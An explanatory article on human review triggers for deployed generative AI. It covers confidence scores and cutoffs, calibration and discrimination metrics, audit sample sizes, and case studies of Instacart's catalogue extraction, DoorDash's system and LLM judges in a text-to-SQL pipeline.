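# Human Review Triggers in Monitoring Deployed Generative AI

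## What a review trigger is and how its numbers work

A review trigger is a rule that sends an output of a deployed AI system to a person for review. Organisations use such rules when a generative model drafts more replies or fills in more database fields than staff could read. Most triggers rely on a confidence score, a number that comes with each output and should indicate how likely that output is to be correct. Outputs that score at or above a cutoff, which many papers call a threshold, go through without review, and the rest go to a person.

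The idea is older than language models. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trace it to selective prediction, in which a classifier answers some inputs and abstains on others, and to "learning to defer", in which a person handles the inputs the classifier abstains on. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services. A deploying organisation wants few errors among the outputs nobody reads, without review taking more staff time than it can spare.

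### One output, from log to correction

An insurer might use a language model to extract accident dates from claim letters. One letter gives the date as 03/04/2026, and the model returns 3 April. The insurer's software first logs the letter and the answer. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, covers this stage in its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, which define an optional record of each request, including the chat history. That format is still in development.

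A scorer then gives the date a number, say 0.72. OpenTelemetry also has fields for this step, which hold the name of the evaluation, the score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and a free-text explanation. Because 0.72 is below the insurer's cutoff of 0.80, the software puts the date in a queue. A claims handler opens the letter, sees that the sender writes dates the American way, and changes the answer to 4 March. The software stores the correction next to the original answer and its score.

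That last step is easy to skip, but skipping it leaves the insurer unable to interpret its scores. Nobody knows whether an answer is right when it is routed, so the insurer can learn what a score of 0.72 means only from stored pairs of scores and verdicts.

In this case the date stays out of the claims database until the handler has looked at it. Holding an output for review stops an error before anyone acts on it, but delays the output. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes a version with two cutoffs, for a system that links published software vulnerabilities to known kinds of attack on vehicles. Links at or above the upper cutoff count as confirmed without an analyst. Links between the two cutoffs go to an analyst, and those below the lower cutoff wait for more evidence or a new analysis. Operators can shift work between the software and the analysts by moving the upper cutoff, without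 retraining anything.

An organisation can also release every output immediately and check some of them afterwards. This avoids delays, but by the time a reviewer finds an error, it has already reached someone, and the reviewer can only repair the damage and help prevent a repeat. How serious this drawback is depends on how reversible the error is. Alves and Vermeersch contrast a wrong entry in a patient record, which is hard to reverse, with a mislabelled support ticket, which is easy to correct.

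### Scores, rules and random samples

Some triggers send outputs to a human reviewer for reasons other than a low score. A rule trigger fires when the request or output has a certain property, such as an empty date field, a failed format check, or a mention of a death in a letter, regardless of the score. A random trigger selects outputs by chance.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, offers all of these in a review service called Amazon Augmented AI. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract* gives sample settings for Textract, which extracts text from scanned forms. Textract is not a generative model, but the same logic applies to generative models.

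One sample setting triggers human review when confidence in the "Pay Date" field is below 65 out of 100 and confidence in each of its words is below 85. Another triggers review when the form has no "Mailing Address" field. A third sends 5% of all results to reviewers, regardless of confidence scores. For other cases, such as a high-stakes topic, AWS lets customers code their own business rules.

Customers can join conditions with "and" or "or". With "and", reviewers see 5% of the low-confidence pay dates, which keeps the queue short. With "or", they see every pay date with a confidence below 60 plus 5% of those above 90. In the "or" setting AWS describes, a pay date with a confidence of 75 triggers no review, so a customer who copied it would not learn how often pay dates with a confidence between 60 and 90 are wrong.

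An audit sample is a random sample of outputs that people check regardless of score, so it can include outputs that score triggers and rule triggers don't flag. People who work through a low-score queue see only low-scoring outputs, and their corrections don't show what errors the cutoff let through. Alves and Vermeersch recommend reviewing a fraction of high-confidence answers for this reason. The checks also help reveal drift, meaning a change in the inputs, the model or its error rate after someone set the cutoff, and they provide data for retraining.

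The scores themselves come from five main sources:

- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes as text when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Papers also call it verbalized confidence.
- Token probability is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, or token, as it generated it. The usual score for a whole answer is the geometric mean, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71.
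- Agreement among repeated answers is the share of several attempts at the same question that give the most common answer, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines it. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7.
- An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, or its own, in a separate call.
- A trained predictor is a separate model, often a small one, fitted on past answers already marked right or wrong.

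Different measures of a model's confidence are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can match its real accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. Practical limits also affect which measure to use, because some commercial models do not return token probabilities, and generating ten repeated answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one.

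### A thousand outputs

Suppose the insurer's model reads 1,000 letters and gets 100 dates wrong. Of the 1,000 dates, 700 pass the cutoff, and 21 of those are wrong. The other 300 go to claims handlers, and 79 of those are wrong. The handlers correct 80% of the wrong dates they see and don't change the right ones.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all outputs accepted without review | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |
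| Accepted-error rate | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 21 / 700 = 3% |
| Review burden | Share of all outputs sent to a person | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs in the queue that reviewers correct | 63 / 79 = 80% |
| Review success rate | Share of reviewed cases that end up correct | (221 + 63) / 300 = 95% |

The handlers fix about 63 wrong dates and miss about 16. With the 21 that nobody looked at, about 37 of the original 100 errors remain.

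Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put the same arithmetic into one line. Their framework, from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, tests whether an AI agent is fit for a particular job under a particular amount of human oversight. The share of all cases that end up correct, *R*, is

$$R = c \cdot a + (1 - c) \cdot a_h$$

where *c* is coverage, *a* is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and *a_h* is the review success rate. For the insurer this comes to 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.947, or about 0.963.

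Catch rate and review success rate are easy to confuse, and mistaking the second for the first makes reviewers look better than they are. A handler who approved all 300 dates without opening a letter would have a catch rate of zero but a review success rate of 74%, because 221 of the dates were already right. The word "caught" is also ambiguous. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports the fraction of would-be errors "caught for review", which means that they reached the queue. By that measure, the insurer's rate would be 79% before any handler had corrected anything.

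If the insurer had picked the 300 dates at random, about 30 of them would have been wrong, the handlers would have fixed 24, and 76 errors would have remained. A perfect score would have put all 100 wrong dates in the queue and left 20 errors. The score in the example achieves most of that improvement, and nearly half of the remaining errors are ones that a handler reviewed and missed. Reviewing all 1,000 letters would still leave 20 errors, and only if the handlers kept fixing 80% of the wrong dates while checking more than three times as many letters.

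The 80% review success rate is the least certain number in the example. Chatrath and colleagues note that an organisation can either measure this rate or assume it, and that it may change with the cutoff, because a stricter selection can leave reviewers with harder cases. The insurer can also work out how good its handlers need to be. If it wants 95% of all dates right, it can tolerate 50 errors. The accepted dates contain 21, which leaves 29 for the queue, so the handlers must fix at least 50 of the 79 errors there, or about 63%. They must also avoid changing correct dates. At the 80% success rate, wrongly changing 2% of the 221 correct dates in the queue would raise the remaining errors from 37 to about 41.

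The 3% accepted-error rate is also hard to pin down, because in real use the insurer doesn't know that 21 of the accepted dates are wrong and has to estimate that number from an audit sample. If it checks 5% of the accepted dates, or 35, it will find about one error on average. About one time in three, the sample would contain no errors, and the insurer might conclude that its cutoff lets no errors through.

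### Calibration and discrimination

Scores can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely scores match observed frequencies. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones.

A score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and scores every answer 0.6. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for a review trigger, since any cutoff accepts everything or nothing. Now suppose every correct date scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97. The ranking is perfect, and a cutoff of 0.98 separates the two groups without a mistake. But a manager who read 0.97 as a 97% chance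 of being correct and set the cutoff at 0.95 would release every error.

The usual measure of discrimination is ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often someone would win a bet that the correct answer has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means the correct output always has the higher score.

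ROC-AUC depends only on the order of scores, so it can't show whether the confidence values themselves are accurate. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares two predictors that are both right 65% of the time. One reports 65% confidence and the other 99%, but any measure based on ranking treats them as equal. At a cutoff of 0.9, the first would send every output to a person and the second would send none, though about a third of its outputs are wrong.

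Expected calibration error (ECE) picks up that gap. It sorts outputs into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the distance between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of outputs in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of outputs, acc(*b*) is the share of the bin that is correct, and conf(*b*) is its mean score. Suppose the outputs are 100 dates. Sixty score 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are correct, a gap of 0.1. The other 40 score 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are correct, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

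That looks respectable, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and that anyone can push it towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy every time. In the example 72 of the 100 dates are right, so a score of 0.72 for each would have an ECE of exactly zero and would tell the insurer nothing about which dates to check. They point to the Brier score as harder to game, since only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimise it. It is the mean squared distance between the score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

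$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The two-level score has a Brier score of 0.198, and the constant 0.72 has one of 0.202. Lower is better, so the two-level score is only slightly better. Alves and Vermeersch explain the small difference with a standard decomposition. The Brier score equals a calibration error, minus a "resolution" term that grows as the score better separates right answers from wrong ones, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the two-level score, this is 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016. The score separates right from wrong only a little (its ROC-AUC is 0.62), and overconfidence in the upper group cancels more than half of that gain.

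Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ROC-AUC, which measures discrimination, less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't show whether answers scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Yona and colleagues put discrimination first, and their case looks stronger for review triggers. As Alves and Vermeersch explain, a rescaling fitted on labelled answers can repair poor calibration but not poor discrimination, because it doesn't change the order of the answers. Calibration matters more when an organisation has no labelled answers to fit a rescaling on, or picks a cutoff such as 0.9 because 90% sounds safe.

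Yona and colleagues simulated what happens when a score only weakly separates correct answers from wrong ones. Their simulated model is wrong 25% of the time, and its score is well calibrated, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71. To bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 5%, the cutoff has to reject 52% of the correct answers. By these figures, if rejected answers go to human review, people would have to read about 62% of all answers. At a ROC-AUC of 0.85, the cutoff still rejects about 28% of the correct answers, and that share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. In the earlier studies they looked at, ROC-AUC values for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

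A single ROC-AUC can obscure how a trigger performs at the cutoff an organisation uses, so Chatrath and colleagues also plot a risk–coverage curve, which shows the accepted-error rate at each level of coverage as the cutoff changes. The insurer's cutoff is one point on such a curve, at 70% coverage and 3% error.

### What practitioners reported to NIST

These measures are well established, but there is no well-established common practice for using them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gathers practitioners' accounts for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87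 papers.

Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. One said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how", and another did not know what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. They also reported a shortage of ground truth (reliable answers to compare outputs with). A paper that Rao and colleagues cite describes ground-truth labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". This is a serious gap for a review trigger because, of the five measures in the insurer's table, all but coverage and review burden require somebody to establish which outputs were wrong. Those two can be calculated from the logs alone.

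Participants wanted organisations to set performance baselines and then "deviation thresholds" that would trigger corrective action or a review. These thresholds apply to the performance of the whole system, unlike the cutoff, which applies to a single output. If the insurer's accepted-error rate rose from 3% to 6%, the rise could cross a deviation threshold and start an investigation. The cutoff alone would go on accepting every date scored above 0.80, even if those scores had become much less reliable.

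Participants also worried about staffing, and asked how human annotation should fit together with LLM judges as systems grow. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, and NIST's summary, *New Report*, includes it among the highlights. All of this evidence comes from notes of discussions in spring 2025. The notes record what experienced people felt they lacked, but they do not measure how many organisations use review triggers or how well those triggers work.

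Model developers' own documents offer little information about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. They call the check an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. An insurer that wants to know whether claim letters scored 0.80 are right 80% of the time will have to check a sample of its own and count the correct ones.

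## Instacart's product catalogue: a low-confidence queue and a random audit

Instacart, a North American grocery-delivery company, uses both a low-score queue and a regular sample to check what language models write into its product catalogue. It calls the system PARSE (Product Attribute Recognition System for E-commerce). Lin describes it in *Scaling Catalog Attribute Extraction with Multi-modal LLMs*, a company blog post dated 1 August 2025.

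PARSE fills in product attributes that customers use to filter searches, such as flavour, size or whether the product is organic. Instacart used to extract these attributes with keyword rules or with a separate text model for each one. Neither method could read a photograph, and both had trouble when, for example, the description of an orange-flavoured product also mentioned grape and strawberry versions.

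With PARSE, an Instacart team describes the attribute it wants, picks a language model, and writes a prompt and a database query that fetches each product's text and images. The model returns a value for each product. It can read "80 sheets" off a photograph of the packaging, or multiply "3 boxes of 124 tissues" to get 372. Lin reports that the first prompt for "organic" was right 95% of the time and took a day to set up, compared with a week under the old methods. Instacart measured that accuracy in its own development work, on the model's output before any review.

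### How the yes-token score works

After the model returns a value, PARSE prompts it again to check whether the value is correct given the product's data. This second prompt contains that data, the attribute's definition and the extracted value. The model must start its reply with "yes" or "no".

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. PARSE takes the probability of "yes" as the first token of the reply and uses it as the confidence score:

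$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here *z* is a logit, and the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. Making the model answer first fixes which token the software reads. It also means the model gives its verdict before writing out any reasoning.

Small choices in this step can change the score. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, "Yes" with a capital 0.20, and "no" 0.10. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested a nearly identical score that uses "True" and "False", and added up the probabilities of each word's spelling variants before comparing the totals. That method would give 0.90 here. With a cutoff of 0.80, the value would go to a person if only "yes" counted, and straight through if the variants were added up. Lin doesn't say whether PARSE adds them up.

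Researchers often call this kind of score P(True). It is the token probability of the model's verdict on a value, rather than of the value itself. This helps when an answer can be written in several acceptable ways. A model might split its probability between "orange" and "orange flavour", making each look doubtful, but still give a probability close to 1 that "orange" is correct when asked to judge it.

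A score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being correct only if the score is well calibrated. The question also covers only the data in the prompt. If a seller lists a sweetened almond milk as unsweetened, "yes" is a reasonable answer to the second prompt, but the catalogue will still be wrong.

### Why a model may approve its own mistakes

PARSE has a model check its own work using the same information it had the first time. If the model chose "grape" because it misread the description of the orange product, it can misread the description again and answer "yes". Seeing "grape" already proposed may make this mistake more likely.

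In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often this happens with trivia questions. They had Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, answer about 7,200 questions and then judge its own answers. It answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

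For 1,000 answers, those rates mean the model would reject 93, of which 78 are wrong. It would approve the other 907, of which 167 (about 18%) are wrong. A rejection is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, but the model's approval is only weak evidence that an answer is right. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten AI agents that work through the command line. The errors they flagged were usually real, but they missed many others.

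Some of this could be because the errors are hard for any model to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own answers to difficult maths problems, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations. Six small models judged wrong answers about medical images, both their own and each other's, without being told which model had written them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

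When Jin and colleagues hid the first answer and had the models answer again, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Medical images are harder than most grocery labels, though, and the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical image questions than on general-purpose ones.

These experiments mostly counted yes-or-no verdicts. PARSE keeps the probability, so a high cutoff can still catch a wrong value that the model approved hesitantly. How much this helps varies a great deal:

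- Phalod found a ROC-AUC of 0.89 for one small model, Qwen-7B, on a set of science questions, compared with 0.56 for a score based on the probabilities of the answers themselves. On questions about common misconceptions, the same model reached only 0.67, and the even smaller TinyLlama got 0.36.
- Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested five models on questions about tables, which are closer to catalogue data. On the harder of two question sets, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4o.
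- *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports 0.67 for a small Llama model, which was much better than the same model's stated confidence.

A ROC-AUC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, so a low-score queue could turn up fewer errors than a random sample. The wording of the second prompt also affects ROC-AUC. Phalod raised it from 0.55 to 0.62 for another small Qwen model on the misconception questions by presenting the check as an audit. Instacart would therefore need to test how well its score works again whenever it changed the model or the scoring prompt. Lin cites earlier research to support the method but doesn't report how well it works on Instacart's own products.

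### The queue and the sample

In production, PARSE flags values with low confidence scores as possible errors, and human auditors review and correct them. PARSE also periodically samples the values extracted for new products. A language model or human auditors grade this sample, and the team treats a drop in quality as a sign that something needs attention.

Suppose PARSE extracts 10,000 values and 1,000 of them score below the cutoff. Auditors check those 1,000, find 200 errors and correct them. The other 9,000 values, which were accepted, could contain 45 errors (0.5%) or 450 (5%), and the auditors would see the same queue either way. If they also checked 300 of the accepted values at random, they would expect to find one or two errors in the first case and about 15 in the second.

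The random sample can't replace the queue, because it is an inefficient way to find errors. Even at a 5% error rate, auditors would have to check 4,000 accepted values to find 200 errors, the number they found in 1,000 values from the queue.

As Lin describes it, the periodic sample is drawn from all new extractions, not only accepted ones. To estimate the error rate among accepted values, Instacart would have to look only at the sampled values that scored above the cutoff, about 270 of every 300 in the example. Because the sample covers only new products, it would also miss values that PARSE extracted correctly but that became wrong when the manufacturer changed the recipe.

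### How many checks an audit needs

The calculations below assume that auditors choose accepted values at random and recognise every error. Lin doesn't say how large Instacart's samples are or how the company draws them.

Suppose auditors check 300 accepted values and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

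$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If the auditors find no errors in 300 random checks, they can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the limit at roughly 3/*n* for a sample of *n* with no errors. Halving the limit to 0.5% takes 600 checks without an error. If the auditors overlook one wrong value in five, the limit for 300 checks rises to about 1.2%.

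An audit that finds only a few errors gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. For example, three errors in 300 checks suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Detecting drift takes more checks, because the auditors have to distinguish a real rise from chance. Suppose Instacart knows that its accepted-error rate is normally 2% and wants to notice if it doubles to 4%. It could set an alarm that goes off when an audit finds a certain number of errors. Each alarm below would go off by chance in about 5% of audits if the rate were still 2%.

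| Values checked | Errors that set off the alarm | Chance of noticing a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 37% |
| 200 | 8 or more | 55% |
| 425 | 14 or more | 80% |

An audit of 100 values would miss the doubling of the error rate more than half the time. In an audit of 425, the auditors would expect 8 or 9 errors at the old rate and 17 at the new one, and the alarm would detect the change four times out of five.

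This assumes that the 2% is known precisely. If it comes from an earlier audit of the same size, that audit has its own sampling error, and the number of checks roughly doubles:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.04-0.02)^2} \approx 900$$

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. Instacart would need about 900 checks in each audit. Pooling several earlier audits into one baseline would bring the number for each new audit back towards 425, if the error rate was stable over that period.

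Using a language model to grade the sample makes large audits cheaper, but the grader's own mistakes distort the result. Suppose the grader made mistakes at the same rates as Gemma in the trivia experiment, approving 68% of wrong values and rejecting 2% of correct ones. It would reject 2.6% of the sample if the true error rate were 2%, and 3.2% if it were 4%. A doubling of the true error rate would look like a small fluctuation, and detecting it with the same reliability would take about 4,700 checks. Instacart could correct for this by having people regrade some of the sample, including values the model approved.

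A single audit of the whole catalogue can also miss a rise in errors on one attribute. Lin found that a cheaper model did about as well as a stronger one on simple attributes, but its accuracy fell by 60% on difficult ones. If the error rate for "low sugar" rose from 2% to 20%, and that attribute made up 1% of the values, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. An attribute where mistakes can hurt someone, such as an allergen label, needs its own audit sample.

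### What Instacart has not published

Lin does not give the cutoff or the size of the review queue, so outsiders can't tell how much work the trigger creates. Lin also leaves out the error rate after review, which they would need to judge whether the trigger makes the catalogue accurate enough.

Even a low error rate could affect many products. Chain Store Age, a retail trade publication, reported that an Instacart system that reads text and images had tagged more than 1.3 billion data points on food and drink, including ingredients and dietary labels. It did not give an error rate or say whether the system is PARSE. If auditors checked 300 of those data points and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 13 million wrong data points.

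Later material adds little. sysdesign-wiki's *Instacart*, a third-party guide to the company's engineering posts, covers posts up to June 2026 but bases its PARSE entry on the August 2025 post. Instacart's *Engineering Manager, Software, Catalog Enrichment* (2026), a May 2026 job advertisement, mentions catalogue systems that combine language models with human review but has no figures on scoring or accuracy.

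DoorDash, a rival delivery company that plans to buy Instacart (L.A. Times, *DoorDash to buy Instacart for $17 billion*, 2026), has published more about a similar system. *TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which DoorDash has used on 31 million products. One model call proposes a value and reports its confidence, and a second call checks the evidence. DoorDash discards low-confidence values and sends a value to human reviewers when the second call finds conflicting or ambiguous evidence.

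Kumar and colleagues tested the system on 500 grocery and alcohol products. The system proposed values for 74.7% of the requested attributes, and human auditors judged 98.2% of those values correct. In an early version, the second call could only pass or fail a value. Of the values it passed, 98.4% were correct, barely more than the 98.2% for all proposed values, so the check had removed few errors. It had also rejected many correct values, so DoorDash added separate verdicts for missing and conflicting evidence.

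DoorDash doesn't publish its confidence cutoff or the share of values it sends to people either. For electronics and home-improvement products, Kumar and colleagues report only the verdicts of the second model call, which approved or found nothing to contradict 97.4% of values. They caution that this is not a human-checked accuracy rate and that the two calls may make the same mistakes because they use models from the same family. They also warn that a one-off audit becomes less representative as the mix of products changes.

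## A text-to-SQL service: other models as scorers

In Instacart's catalogue, a model checks its own extraction. An organisation can also have a different model, an LLM judge, grade each output. Judges are common for database queries, summaries and advice because these have no fixed list of right answers. For example, two queries can look quite different and return the same rows. Correct labels are also expensive. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) points out that specialised questions need expert graders, and that nobody has collected answers in advance for the open-ended questions AI agents face in live use.

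A judge usually receives the request, the output, the grading rules and any evidence, such as a source document. It returns a verdict, a score, or a probability for each possible verdict. Some designs include a verdict for uncertainty. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had language models check translations of English sentences into formal logic and answer yes, no or "?". Guided by these verdicts, reviewers could bring a dataset to 90% accuracy by checking fewer than 20% of its translations, compared with more than 76% without guidance.

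Judges can be much more accurate when they have evidence to check against. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on detecting made-up content. Given the source document, the judges matched about 69% of the benchmark's labels on summaries. On general answers with no reference text, they matched 54% to 56% of the human labels, barely better than a coin flip. Their average confidence on those answers was still 0.91 or higher, so a confidence cutoff would have been little use. The two sets also differ in their texts and in where their labels came from, so the evidence may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

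### An audit of a production judge

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) tested the LLM judge in a working system that writes questions about a telecom customer table and turns them into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The system's output is used in a tool with about 30 daily users and in the training data for in-house models.

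Three models each write a query for the same question. If at least two queries return the same rows, the system keeps that result. Otherwise, the models debate. The chosen query then goes to a judge, originally gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The judge received a description of the table, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, and answered "faithful", "minor issue" or "unfaithful".

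Analysts who looked at the rejected queries kept finding good ones. Two of the authors therefore labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had rejected. An outside annotator who had not seen their labels or the judges' verdicts agreed with them on 95.7%. Counting minor issues as faithful, the results were:

| | People: faithful | People: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faithful | 44 | 6 | 50 |
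| Judge: unfaithful | 148 | 36 | 184 |
| Total | 192 | 42 | 234 |

The judge agreed with people on 80 queries, or 34%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of such agreement goes beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader accepts queries. The judge accepted 21% of the queries and people accepted 82%, so by chance they would both accept about 17.5% and both reject about 14.1%. These add up to a *p_e* of 0.316, which gives a kappa of 0.04. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement can be misleading because a judge that accepted every query would agree with people 82% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

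Liu and colleagues traced 98 of the 148 wrong rejections to one mistake. A column of income codes contains the letters A to E, "z" and blanks, and both E ("other") and z ("not provided") are legitimate. The judge had these codes in its ten sample rows but treated only A to D as valid, and it rejected queries for including "invalid grades" that the question had never asked to exclude. The count is somewhat uncertain, because when Liu and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini itself sort the same 148 cases as a check, it put only 68% of the 98 in this category.

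Removing the sample rows from the prompt fixed 93 of the 98 and raised kappa to 0.37. But the judge then accepted about 25 of the 42 unfaithful queries, compared with 6 before. This could make it a worse review trigger, because a wrongly accepted query goes out unread, while a wrong rejection takes some of a reviewer's time.

### Replacing the judge

The 234 queries put the old judge at a disadvantage, because most were drawn from those it had rejected. Another 200, described as a uniform random sample, were also labelled, and three possible replacements for the judge were tested on both sets in April and May 2026.

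| Judge | Kappa, 234 mostly rejected queries | Kappa, 200 other queries | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini (original) | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The second set gives a fairer comparison, but it seems to contain more bad queries than normal. Qwen rejected 40 of its 200 queries (20%), compared with about 10% of the wider collection.

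Qwen is an open model that the team runs on its own hardware. To compare it with Opus, the authors labelled 96 queries on which the two disagreed. Qwen was right on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The team now uses Qwen to judge the routine traffic because it is cheaper. The saving may be larger than the table shows, since the paper's token counts and prices imply that Opus costs about $52 per 1,000 queries.

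These results may not carry over to another database. On a public set of financial questions, gpt-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 17% of queries, compared with 4.7% of the faithful ones among the 234. Experts had written the reference answers for the public set, but the authors found errors in 27 of 106, and an outside annotator confirmed 23. The team now labels a new set of queries and retests its judges whenever the table or a model changes.

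### Disagreement as a trigger

An organisation can also use disagreement between judges to decide what people review. In the simplest version, two judges grade each output, and a person reviews the output only if their verdicts differ. This doesn't require a confidence score, so it works with judges that return only a verdict.

Using disagreement between two models to trigger human review requires both to be competent judges. On the 234 queries, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini disagreed 154 times, so people would have had to read two-thirds of the queries, even though gpt-5.4-mini was already right in 142 of the 154. It disagreed with Qwen only 19 times, with one model right in 12 cases and the other in 7. Those cases are harder, so they are a better use of a person's time.

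For high-stakes work, the team uses three judges (gpt-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus) and accepts a verdict only if all three agree. The judges agreed on 210 of the same 234 queries (89.7%), leaving 24 for human review. Kappa was 0.79 on those 210, compared with about 0.7 for Qwen or Opus alone on all 234.

The comparison overstates the performance of the three judges, because the 0.79 excludes the queries that were hardest for them. When a majority vote of the same three decided every query, kappa was 0.73, so most of the improvement came from handing over the difficult queries. Adding gpt-4o-mini as a fourth judge cut the share of queries decided automatically to 29%.

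The three judges cost $31 per 1,000 queries, and Liu and colleagues estimate another $15 to $30 for the reviewers. At their assumed wage of $10 to $20 an hour, that pays for less than a minute of review per query. They don't report how many errors reviewers correct.

The published scores also imply that about 10 of the 210 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Reviewers would not see these errors, so even if they judged their 24 queries perfectly, about 10 errors would remain, compared with about 18 when Qwen alone judged all 234 queries.

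### When judges share a blind spot

Models used as judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

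This matters a great deal for a disagreement trigger. Suppose two judges each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 80 of 1,000 outputs:

| Outcome | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody reviews the output | 6 | 48 |
| Verdicts split, so a person reviews it | 147 | 65 |

The correlated judges send fewer cases to human review but let through about eight times as many wrong verdicts. A manager who tracked only the number of reviews would think the correlated pair was better.

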